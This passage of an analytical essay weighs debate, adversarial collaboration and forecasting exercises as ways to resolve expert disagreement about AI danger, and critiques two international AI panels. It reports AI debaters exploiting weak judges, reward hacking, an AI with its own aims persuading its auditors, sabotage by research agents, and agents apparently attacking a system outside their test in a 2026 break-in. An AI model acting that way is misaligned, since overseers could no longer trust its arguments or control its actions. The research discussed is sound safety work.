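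The theory also assumed that the honest side had almost unlimited resources. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, pointed out that the honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, one that multiplies with each small increase in the size of the problem. They designed rules under which the honest side can win with a manageable number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many. Human critics have the same problem when a company can produce material faster than they can examine it. A hearing could ease this somewhat by letting critics pick a few results that the company must reproduce in front of the referee.

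*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiments that followed, which had mixed results. In early trials on questions about a text, short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and judges were then more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that stronger AI debaters helped weaker judges in the same set-up, and that judges were more accurate when the debaters wrote several versions of an argument and used the one rated most persuasive. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text, judges who saw a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered alone.

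Debate therefore seems to pass knowledge from the advocates to the judge, and does little if the advocates know no more than the judge does. Advocates arguing over whether an impurity caused tumours in rats would have known a good deal that a physicist on the panel did not. Christiano and LeCun know far more about AI than a judge would, but it is unclear that either is better at predicting whether an AI takeover will happen within three years, so a judge might learn from their debate without making a more accurate prediction.

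### Judges who already have an opinion

Real judges have opinions before they hear anything, and two recent studies took this into account. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each person judged the truth of factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. They answered once without help, then again after questioning either two AI advocates on opposite sides or a single AI adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind. They also tested climate claims, but only with AI judges.

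Carro and colleagues used little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). They arranged for about half the judges to start with a correct general belief and half with a wrong one. Each judge either read one debate, with three short statements from each side, or dealt with a single adviser. They analysed the decisions of 507 people across five experiments.

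| Judges and subject | No help | After a debate | No help | After one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Little-known science and technology | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The figures are the share of correct answers. Debate helped in every row, and a single adviser mostly did not. In the COVID-19 study, judges with mainstream views also switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often in debates (8.6%) than in sessions with one adviser (22.9%). For the sceptics, the difference between debate and one adviser was small enough to be due to chance.

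Debate helped Carro's judges, whose beliefs had been misleading them, but it left them only slightly more accurate than chance. The reported percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Coin tosses would have got about 46 right. The improvement is useful, but nobody should decide whether to release an AI model at that level of accuracy. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily have been due to chance.

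In both studies, the single adviser was right only half the time, whereas a real adviser would usually be right more often. The COVID-19 results allow a rough correction for this. Judges were correct in about 84% of sessions after hearing an adviser who argued for the right answer, and in about 37% after hearing one who argued for the wrong answer. If the adviser had been right 70% of the time, judges would therefore have been correct in about 70% of sessions, the same as after a debate. A more reliable adviser would have helped them more than a debate did.

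This calculation is probably the experiments' most useful guide to choosing between an adversarial procedure and a single expert body. When expert panels are nearly always right, adding an opposing advocate mostly adds a risk that judges will be persuaded to reject the correct answer. When panels are right less than about 70% of the time, a debate is better, and it limits the damage when the panel is wrong. The threshold is only rough, because judges may trust a national academy more than an anonymous chatbot, which would make a good panel more helpful and a mistaken one more harmful. Nobody knows how often panels are right about AI danger, but the extent of disagreement among leading experts is reason to suspect that the figure is low.

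All of these experiments also had an answer key, which forecasters who argue over AI risk do not.

Carro and colleagues also tested ways of combining several people's judgments. A weighted vote did best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion between judges was riskier. On panels of similar judges, a lone judge with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one, even when the judge who was right had been more confident. On diverse panels the pattern reversed. This is another reason to mix disciplines on a panel of scientist-judges. Each judge should also write down a verdict before the discussion.

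AI judges might save a sponsor money, but the effect of debate on them is too inconsistent to rely on yet. In the same study, they started out far more accurate than people and gained less from debate. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The debaters wrote their statements at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges may favour whoever speaks second. A science court could easily do the same by having case managers submit their written statements on the same day.

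### Advocates who out-argue everyone

The debates in those studies were between two copies of the same AI model, so neither side was more skilled than the other. In a real hearing, one side may have much better help. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much that could matter. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation in which an AI system or a human argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a neutral topic.

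The strongest human competitors were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win bonuses for persuading people. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said in their place, they shifted opinion by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI. None of the 275 people the researchers tested did better than the AI average. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

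Most of the AI systems' advantage came from how much they wrote. They produced about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

These results show that a large quantity of plausible material can move opinion, whether or not the case behind it is sound. They don't show that AI makes people believe false things, because the topics were political opinions without a right answer and nobody argued the other side. Even with an opponent present, judges can be swayed by more than the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that judges of AI debates about detective stories shifted towards whichever side used manipulative styles of argument, such as padding and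 jargon, even though the evidence stayed the same.

The threat is greatest when a hearing is about an AI system. A company could use its best model to argue that the model is safe, against a critic with a small budget and weaker tools. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with aims of its own could also use persuasion on its auditors. The system would then be arguing its own case, and the judge would have no obvious way to tell whether its arguments were sound or only persuasive.

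Training AI debaters has had mixed effects. According to Carro and colleagues, researchers who trained debaters against a weaker AI judge found that the judge became more accurate on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit its weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues reported in 2026 that training by debate reduced reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure, compared with a standard method that uses AI feedback. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl 2025) lists four things a developer would have to establish before relying on such training to stop an AI research agent from sabotaging its work: the agent has become good at debating, good debating implies that it is mostly honest, it stays about as honest once in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. A science court similarly assumes that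 sound arguments from its human advocates usually win and that the sponsor can survive an occasional wrong finding.

Both sides in a hearing should have the same word limits and time to reply. Hackenburg and colleagues' results support this directly, although they come from short chats with members of the public, not from scientists reading technical submissions. Each side should declare what AI help it used, and the sponsor should offer both the same tools. A company shouldn't be allowed to use the model under examination to write its defence, though that rule may be hard to enforce. Choosing judges with some background knowledge also helps a little, because the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

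Judges can check whether something other than evidence is changing their minds. When first chosen, each judge could write down probabilities for the disputed claims, then revise them after the written exchange and again after the oral session, naming the evidence behind each change. If a judge moves from 30% to 70% during the oral session and cannot name a new fact, the referee should ask both sides to put their final arguments in writing, and the judge should wait a few days before giving a verdict.

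## Adversarial exercises on AI danger and what they changed

Exercises in which people argued about AI danger had no known correct answers to check against, so the organizers could measure only whether participants changed their minds and what might have changed them. Few participants changed their minds, but the better exercises showed where the two sides disagree.

### Fact forums

In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler discussed the science court in *Engines of Creation*, the book that made nanotechnology widely known. He worried about technologies that nobody had built yet, chiefly machines that assemble products molecule by molecule and AI systems that can do engineering. Governments would need policies for them in advance, so someone had to judge technical claims that no experiment could yet test directly. Drexler proposed "fact forums", in which opposing experts would state their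 main claims, a referee would help them identify the undisputed ones, and a panel would report on the rest.

The new name avoided the word that had caused Kantrowitz so much trouble, but the subject was harder to review. Researchers can test a pesticide by feeding it to rats. If a machine exists only as a design, they can check whether it is consistent with the laws of physics, but the rest of the argument is about what people will build and how they will use it.

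Drexler later had this kind of dispute himself. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought that molecular assemblers could not work, because the "fingers" that placed each atom would be too fat and too sticky. The two argued in open letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and Smalley ended by accusing him of frightening children. A referee could probably have shortened the exchange by first getting them to agree on what an assembler was.

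### Adversarial collaboration

In 2001 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman published a protocol for adversarial collaboration with Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig, after Kahneman and Hertwig had tested a disagreement of their own with Mellers as arbiter. Its main rules are these:

- The two sides design a study together, with an arbiter whom both accept.
- Before it starts, each side says which results would change its mind, at least to some extent, and the arbiter writes the answers down.
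- Both accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may then propose another experiment.
- They publish the results together, whatever they are.

The third rule allows for the fact that people get much better at finding flaws in a study once they dislike its result.

The method works best when the disagreement comes from a detail nobody has noticed. In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez got opposite results on whether people are more committed to a goal they have helped to set. They ran four experiments together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as the neutral party, and traced the difference largely to the instructions. Latham had given people reasons for the goals he assigned, while Erez had assigned them curtly, so each had been right about their own experiments.

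A much larger test, published in *Nature* in April 2025, compared two competing theories of consciousness. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. Stanislas Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become aware of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions before a consortium of researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images.

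Tononi's theory predicted lasting synchrony between areas at the back of the brain while an image stayed in view, and the researchers did not find it. Dehaene's theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the image disappeared, and they mostly did not find that either. Neither side gave up its theory, and each argued in the paper reporting the results that they damaged its theory less than they seemed to. After the team announced its first results in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling Tononi's theory, known as integrated information theory, pseudoscience.

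Outsiders gained more than the theorists did, because outsiders can compare each recorded prediction with what happened. Sponsors should probably expect the same of any adversarial collaboration and judge it by what decision-makers learn from it.

*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025) used data from 6,181 participants in the United States to test rival claims about whether political ideology affects how readily people revise their beliefs on evidence. Researchers can't settle disputes over AI danger in the same way, because they have no sample of civilisations that built advanced AI. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, and Gregory Mitchell noted in 2009 that adversarial collaboration is easiest when the two sides already agree on how to test their theories, which is also when it is least needed.

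### The 2022 tournament

Tetlock also co-authored the main studies applying the idea to AI danger, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran. From June to October 2022 the institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 participants and 172 questions. Some participants specialized in particular risks, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants went through four stages of deliberation, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

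Unlike the law students in the tavern case, advocates with the second incentive have a reason to avoid slanted arguments, because misleading a colleague earns them nothing. The incentive only works for questions that are settled in time to pay the forecasters. No organiser can pay out on a forecast for 2100 while the forecasters are still working, and nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction.

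The groups ended far apart. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the final medians:

| | Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Neither group had persuaded the other much after months of debate.

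By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows:

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 7.2% | 25% |
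| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In 2022, the superforecasters expected AI to win an Olympiad gold in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025.

The experts' estimate of extinction is not necessarily more trustworthy because they forecast AI progress better, since they did worse than the superforecasters on climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than the superforecasters did. Specialists seem to have expected fast progress in their own fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology.

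Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical participant did no better than a formula that extended the existing trend. Participants' short-term accuracy was unrelated to how worried they were about the long term, so an official can't use it to decide whose view of extinction to adopt. This is a fairly weak test, because accuracy varied little between the groups and most of the answered questions had nothing to do with AI danger. More answers are due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

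### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

Some readers thought the tournament had failed to change minds because the participants hadn't really engaged with each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many of them had barely encountered the arguments about human extinction from AI before. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, who spent much more time on the exercise.

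The sceptics were eleven people, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were eleven AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which had funded the project and was a major funder of AI safety research. Over eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, usually with a moderator. On the calls, each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

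The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

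The exercise probably contributed little even to this modest narrowing. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to governments and the public taking notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The institute had no comparison group that followed the same news without joining the discussion, so nobody can say how much the discussion contributed.

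More effort also went into persuading the sceptics. Only they received a reading list on AI risk and question sessions with outside experts. The concerned group received no matching course in the history of failed predictions about technology, which was an important part of the sceptics' case. Organisers of a hearing would do well to assign reading to both sides.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. When asked afterwards for the best arguments on each side, both groups gave much the same lists, including the sceptics' point that killing every last human is very hard. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about events that killed more than 60% of humanity, the sceptics' median estimate rose to 1%, but the concerned group's was 32%. The possibility of survivors in remote places therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement.

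### The search for cruxes

The participants also looked for cruxes that would have an answer by 2030. They and the institute's staff came up with about 250 ideas. The staff turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts and set aside about an hour for each of four of them.

A good crux requires people to disagree about whether something will happen but agree about what it would mean. As a perfect example, suppose Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely if it does not. They differ only because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. In 2030 they will see whether it has happened, and they will then agree about the risk of extinction.

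The real participants disagreed mostly about what events would mean. The institute also asked them how explosive growth, defined as world output rising by more than 15% in a year before 2070, would affect the chance of catastrophe. Ten said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some reasoned that such growth would show people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others that the AI was powerful enough to be dangerous. Christiano and LeCun seem to disagree mainly about the speed of progress, but this result suggests that fast progress alone might not bring two such people to agree.

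These are the median answers to some of the stronger questions:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| A developer disables a model that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
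| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |

The figures in each cell are group medians, so they don't fit together as neatly as one person's would.

The question about METR was among the best at reducing disagreement, and it was expected to close about 5% of the gap between the typical pair, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. If METR found these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. If it did not, the concerned group would become slightly less worried, because AI would have advanced for years without becoming dangerous in this way.

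The figure is so low partly because of arithmetic. If someone whose estimate is 0.1% thought an event had a 20% chance of raising it to 1%, their estimate should already be at least 0.2%. A sceptic who thinks consistently can't expect even a very good question to change their estimate much.

The crux in the third row would probably have slightly widened the gap between two participants, because both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds. The estimate of one concerned participant, whom the report calls Riley, would have fallen from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried and risen to 33.8% otherwise. A sceptic called Claire, whose estimate was already close to zero, would not have changed it either way. Christiano is one of the five researchers, and his Toronto lectures gave no sign that he had halved his estimate.

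The fourth row is similar, because each group would change its views most if people like themselves changed theirs. For a sponsor, this means that a finding by one camp's favourite experts will do little to persuade the other camp, even if it is correct.

After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the question in the second row is no longer just hypothetical, because its list of power-seeking behaviour includes autonomous hacking by an AI system. LeCun disputes that OpenAI's agents acted autonomously, saying they did what their makers had asked. Someone would also have to decide whether OpenAI's response amounted to disabling a system. Even a clear yes would have moved the median sceptic's estimate only from about 0.1% to 0.2%.

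All these figures warrant caution. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if AI caused two separate and increasingly deadly events by 2030 was 37% after ten minutes' thought. After an hour on a near-identical question, it was 17%, with individual answers ranging from 6% to 90%. People were also poor at predicting what would change their minds. The concerned participants had mostly not expected new policies to affect their estimates much, but news about policy was the most common reason they gave for lowering them.

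The subtitle of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), refers to "the limits" of adversarial collaboration, where the earlier version had "the Potential and Pitfalls". The new wording undersells the exercise, which failed to produce agreement but ruled out some popular explanations for the disagreement.

### Why the estimates moved so little

The participants had already heard most of the arguments, and discussion gave them few new facts. People who have weighed the same evidence have no reason to change their views much just because they meet. This explanation reflects least badly on the participants, and it probably accounts for much of why their views changed so little.

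They also started from different assumptions about what normally happens. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether it is more extraordinary to claim that AI will kill everyone or that people will survive alongside something much cleverer than themselves.

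The estimated risk depends heavily on which outcome is treated as the default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic lists five things that must all go wrong before humanity dies out and gives each a 50% chance. The risk is then about 3%. Someone concerned instead lists five things that must all go right and gives each an 80% chance. Humanity then has only about a 33% chance of surviving, so the risk is about 67%. Both people multiplied correctly, and the second was more optimistic at every step. The participants noticed this effect, and one of them called the two styles "default-success" and "default-failure".

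This is a dispute about the burden of proof. In the aspartame case, a statute specified which side lost if the evidence fell short. Here each forecaster had chosen a rule without stating it, and eight weeks of argument about AI could not settle which rule was right. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. The concerned group thought that waiting for a demonstration might mean acting too late.

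A single percentage may also hide what people mean by it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a six-sided die you have only partly seen. One side has a star, two do not, and you know nothing about the other three. If someone asks how confident you can be of rolling a star, one in six is a reasonable answer. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might say four in six. Most of the uncertainty about AI risk comes from ignorance, like the three unseen sides. A sceptic who counts only demonstrated dangers and a concerned expert who counts those nobody has ruled out could therefore give very different numbers while agreeing about what is known. This can't explain all of the disagreement, since these participants also disagreed about particular events before 2030, but a hearing could collect both numbers.

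The most surprising result concerned time, and it came when the institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, including AI halving the human population or making life miserable for most people.

| When a bad outcome first occurs | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

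Again these are medians, so the rows do not add up exactly. The two groups' forecasts nearly agree over a thousand years, and both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 (88% and 90%). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics expected machines to remain clumsy in the physical world for a long time, businesses to adopt them slowly and some crucial tasks to still need people.

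Timing matters a good deal to policy, because someone who expects to have four centuries can reasonably wait for a warning and someone who expects two decades can't. The size of the risk estimates may matter less than it seems. One sceptic said policy should be the same for a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies as for a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". Several others called their own estimates worrying. A sponsor who asked only for probabilities would have missed this, and might have spent the whole budget trying to resolve a disagreement that did not affect the decision.

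Estimates may change faster in response to events than to argument. Cotra notes that people once argued over whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and that the industry has since done all three. She thinks scientists have a chance of agreeing on enough to support serious technical standards in time, because faster AI progress also produces more evidence.

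LeCun and Christiano drew opposite lessons from the Hugging Face break-in, which is a reason for some doubt. In 2023 someone warned the institute that people who expect AI to be harmless will assume any alarming result is a technicality, while those who expect danger will imagine the worst version of it.

### A public vote and a joint list

The best-known public debate on the subject took place in Toronto in June 2023, at the Munk Debates. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. The Munk Debates award victory to the side that gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won.

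An official can learn almost nothing from this result. A three-point change could come from people who voted only once. The motion set no minimum size for the threat, so someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both have voted yes. The debaters did not have to answer particular claims or state what they agreed on. The debate may well have been a good introduction for people new to the subject, which is a reasonable purpose for a public event.

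A quieter exercise in 2025 was more useful. That April a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes vastly superhuman within a few years. The same month Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argued that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. In November members of the two groups published a joint list of their points of agreement in the magazine *Asterisk*.

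The two groups agreed that AI will be a normal technology until it can do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They accepted that it might not arrive this decade. They also agreed that researchers have not solved the problem of making AI reliably do what its makers intend, and that nobody should put today's systems in charge of critical infrastructure. Both groups supported transparency, audits and reporting by AI companies, and wanted governments to be able to detect a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research.

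None of this required anyone to change a forecast. The list works much like the accepted facts in the Task Force's procedure, although it mixes facts with policy, which Kantrowitz would have disliked. A legislator could act on it while the two groups go on disagreeing about 2027. Its weakness is that the authors chose the topics themselves and had an incentive to choose ones they could agree on. A referee could have pressed them to write an equally careful list of disagreements, as Scroggin's conflict-clarifying conference would have required.

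### Later exercises and the missing science court

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, whom it surveys roughly every month. Panel members do not have to answer each other's arguments, but the repeated surveys can show when opinion shifted and which events came just before. The panel could also supply the comparison group that the 2023 exercise lacked, if the institute had some members debate for two months while the rest only answered the surveys.

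AI may also make these exercises cheaper to run. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used it to help opposing researchers in a psychology dispute. In a dispute about AI danger, the two sides would first have to agree on which company's model to use, and some of those worried about the danger might refuse to use any.

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have convened a science court on AI danger or found a government willing to sponsor one. Since the Hugging Face break-in, the arguments have mostly taken place at events such as a Harvard Law School forum in November. Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026) reports that scholars there discussed what the attack means for government. Such discussions can produce good ideas, but the speakers do not have to agree on a list of facts, and no official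 has to respond.

A sponsor who wanted to try could reasonably start with the 2023 question about METR, which was whether current models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. Tests could refute each part, and the median sceptic said that a yes would multiply their estimate of the risk by ten. The sceptics would need to choose half of the testers, because a verdict from METR alone might carry little weight with them. Both sides would also need to write down beforehand what they would conclude from each result. In 2023 some concerned forecasters said that a yes would make them less worried, since it would show that the tests worked and might push governments to act.

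## How single expert panels on AI handle disagreement

No government seems to have sponsored a hearing on AI danger, but many have backed expert panels on it. The two main international panels are the group that writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second. The founders of both wanted officials to learn where experts agree and where they disagree. But officials learn little from the panels about how far apart experts are on loss of control and the pace of progress, the subjects that divide Christiano and LeCun.

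### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated representatives to an advisory panel for the second edition of the report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The panel commented on drafts, which a separate team of over 30 people wrote under Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads. Outside specialists read early drafts. A group of senior researchers, the advisory panel, and reviewers from companies and civil society then read a combined draft.

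The writers considered all these comments and used them "where appropriate". At least for the first edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures* gives the chair the final say. According to the summary in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the rules also require the writers to explain where and why experts disagree, and allow them to include dissenting views.

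The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, included people who disagree with him. Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, although both think any probability of extinction from AI is a guess. But readers can't tell which sentences they argued over. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any writer. Nobody therefore has to defend a particular sentence in public, which was Kantrowitz's complaint about committees.

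The published account of the process does not mention any public reply to objections. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all had reviewers. If one of them asked for softer wording, readers would not know whether the writers agreed. Nothing suggests that the companies weakened the text, but the writers could remove the doubt by publishing the reviewers' comments and their own replies, as the UN's climate panel does.

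### Wording that everyone can accept

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks," they write in the executive summary, adding that the systems are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. LeCun could accept that current systems lack these capabilities, and Christiano could accept that they are improving. An official reading this passage would not learn that Christiano fears a takeover within three years while LeCun is not worried at all.

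The passage on jobs in the same summary is more informative. It describes how some economists expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, while others think automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. The full report has a separate section on loss of control, with room for more detail, but many officials will read only the summary.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes it as plausible that AI progress will slow or plateau by 2030, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. This range is honest about the uncertainty, but it covers almost every possible outcome, so hardly any evidence could count against it. It also doesn't show how many experts expect each outcome. The report does include forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute, which readers can check later.

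### The United Nations panel

The General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in an open call that autumn. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, considering region and gender as well as expertise, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members share a nationality. In March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Members serve as individuals and must disclose their interests, and the UN does not review or approve their findings.

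The panel must assess AI's opportunities and risks every year, but it may not recommend policies or examine military uses. It may also publish shorter briefs on pressing subjects. Its first output, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), appeared on 1 July, four months after the members first met and a few days before governments discussed it in Geneva.

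The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. In the preliminary report, members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning "unanimous". Ressa told reporters that the panel had been deliberately cautious and required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Applied strictly, that rule would defeat the mandate, because a claim that half the members believe and half reject would be left out, and officials would not learn of the dispute.

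The economics section compares forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply, but the members gave no comparable range for loss of control. They wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and that the risk of losing control of one or more agents grows as people give them more freedom to act. The report ends with seven examples of areas where the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, which include jobs, the environment and the AI supply chain, but not loss of control or the pace of progress.

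Losing control of one agent is also a much smaller event than the one the Safety Report defines. The Hugging Face break-in later that July would probably count under the UN wording, because OpenAI's agents attacked a system outside their test. It would not count under the Safety Report's definition as long as people could still shut the agents down. Part of the apparent sharp rise in danger between February and July therefore comes from the change in definition, which readers comparing the two documents could easily miss.

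The two documents also differ on how AI might progress. The UN members' account of possible futures ends with self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology". They mention shortages of energy and data but do not list a plateau as a possibility, though Bengio's other team had called one plausible five months earlier.

Critics noticed the missing disagreement within days. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had presented "a smoothed broad consensus". They asked it to publish its threshold for consensus and how it handles minority positions. They also thought the emphasis on catastrophic risk mirrored the research interests of some prominent members. Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so at least one of the critics had supported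 the idea.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objected that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. Yet the panel's report attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. The panel's forty members may find it easier to agree on a definition that assigns no blame.

The two panels are also not fully independent. Besides Bengio, two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report, which the UN panel cites for several of its main points. Officials should not count the two panels' findings as separate confirmations.

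### How to speak of catastrophe

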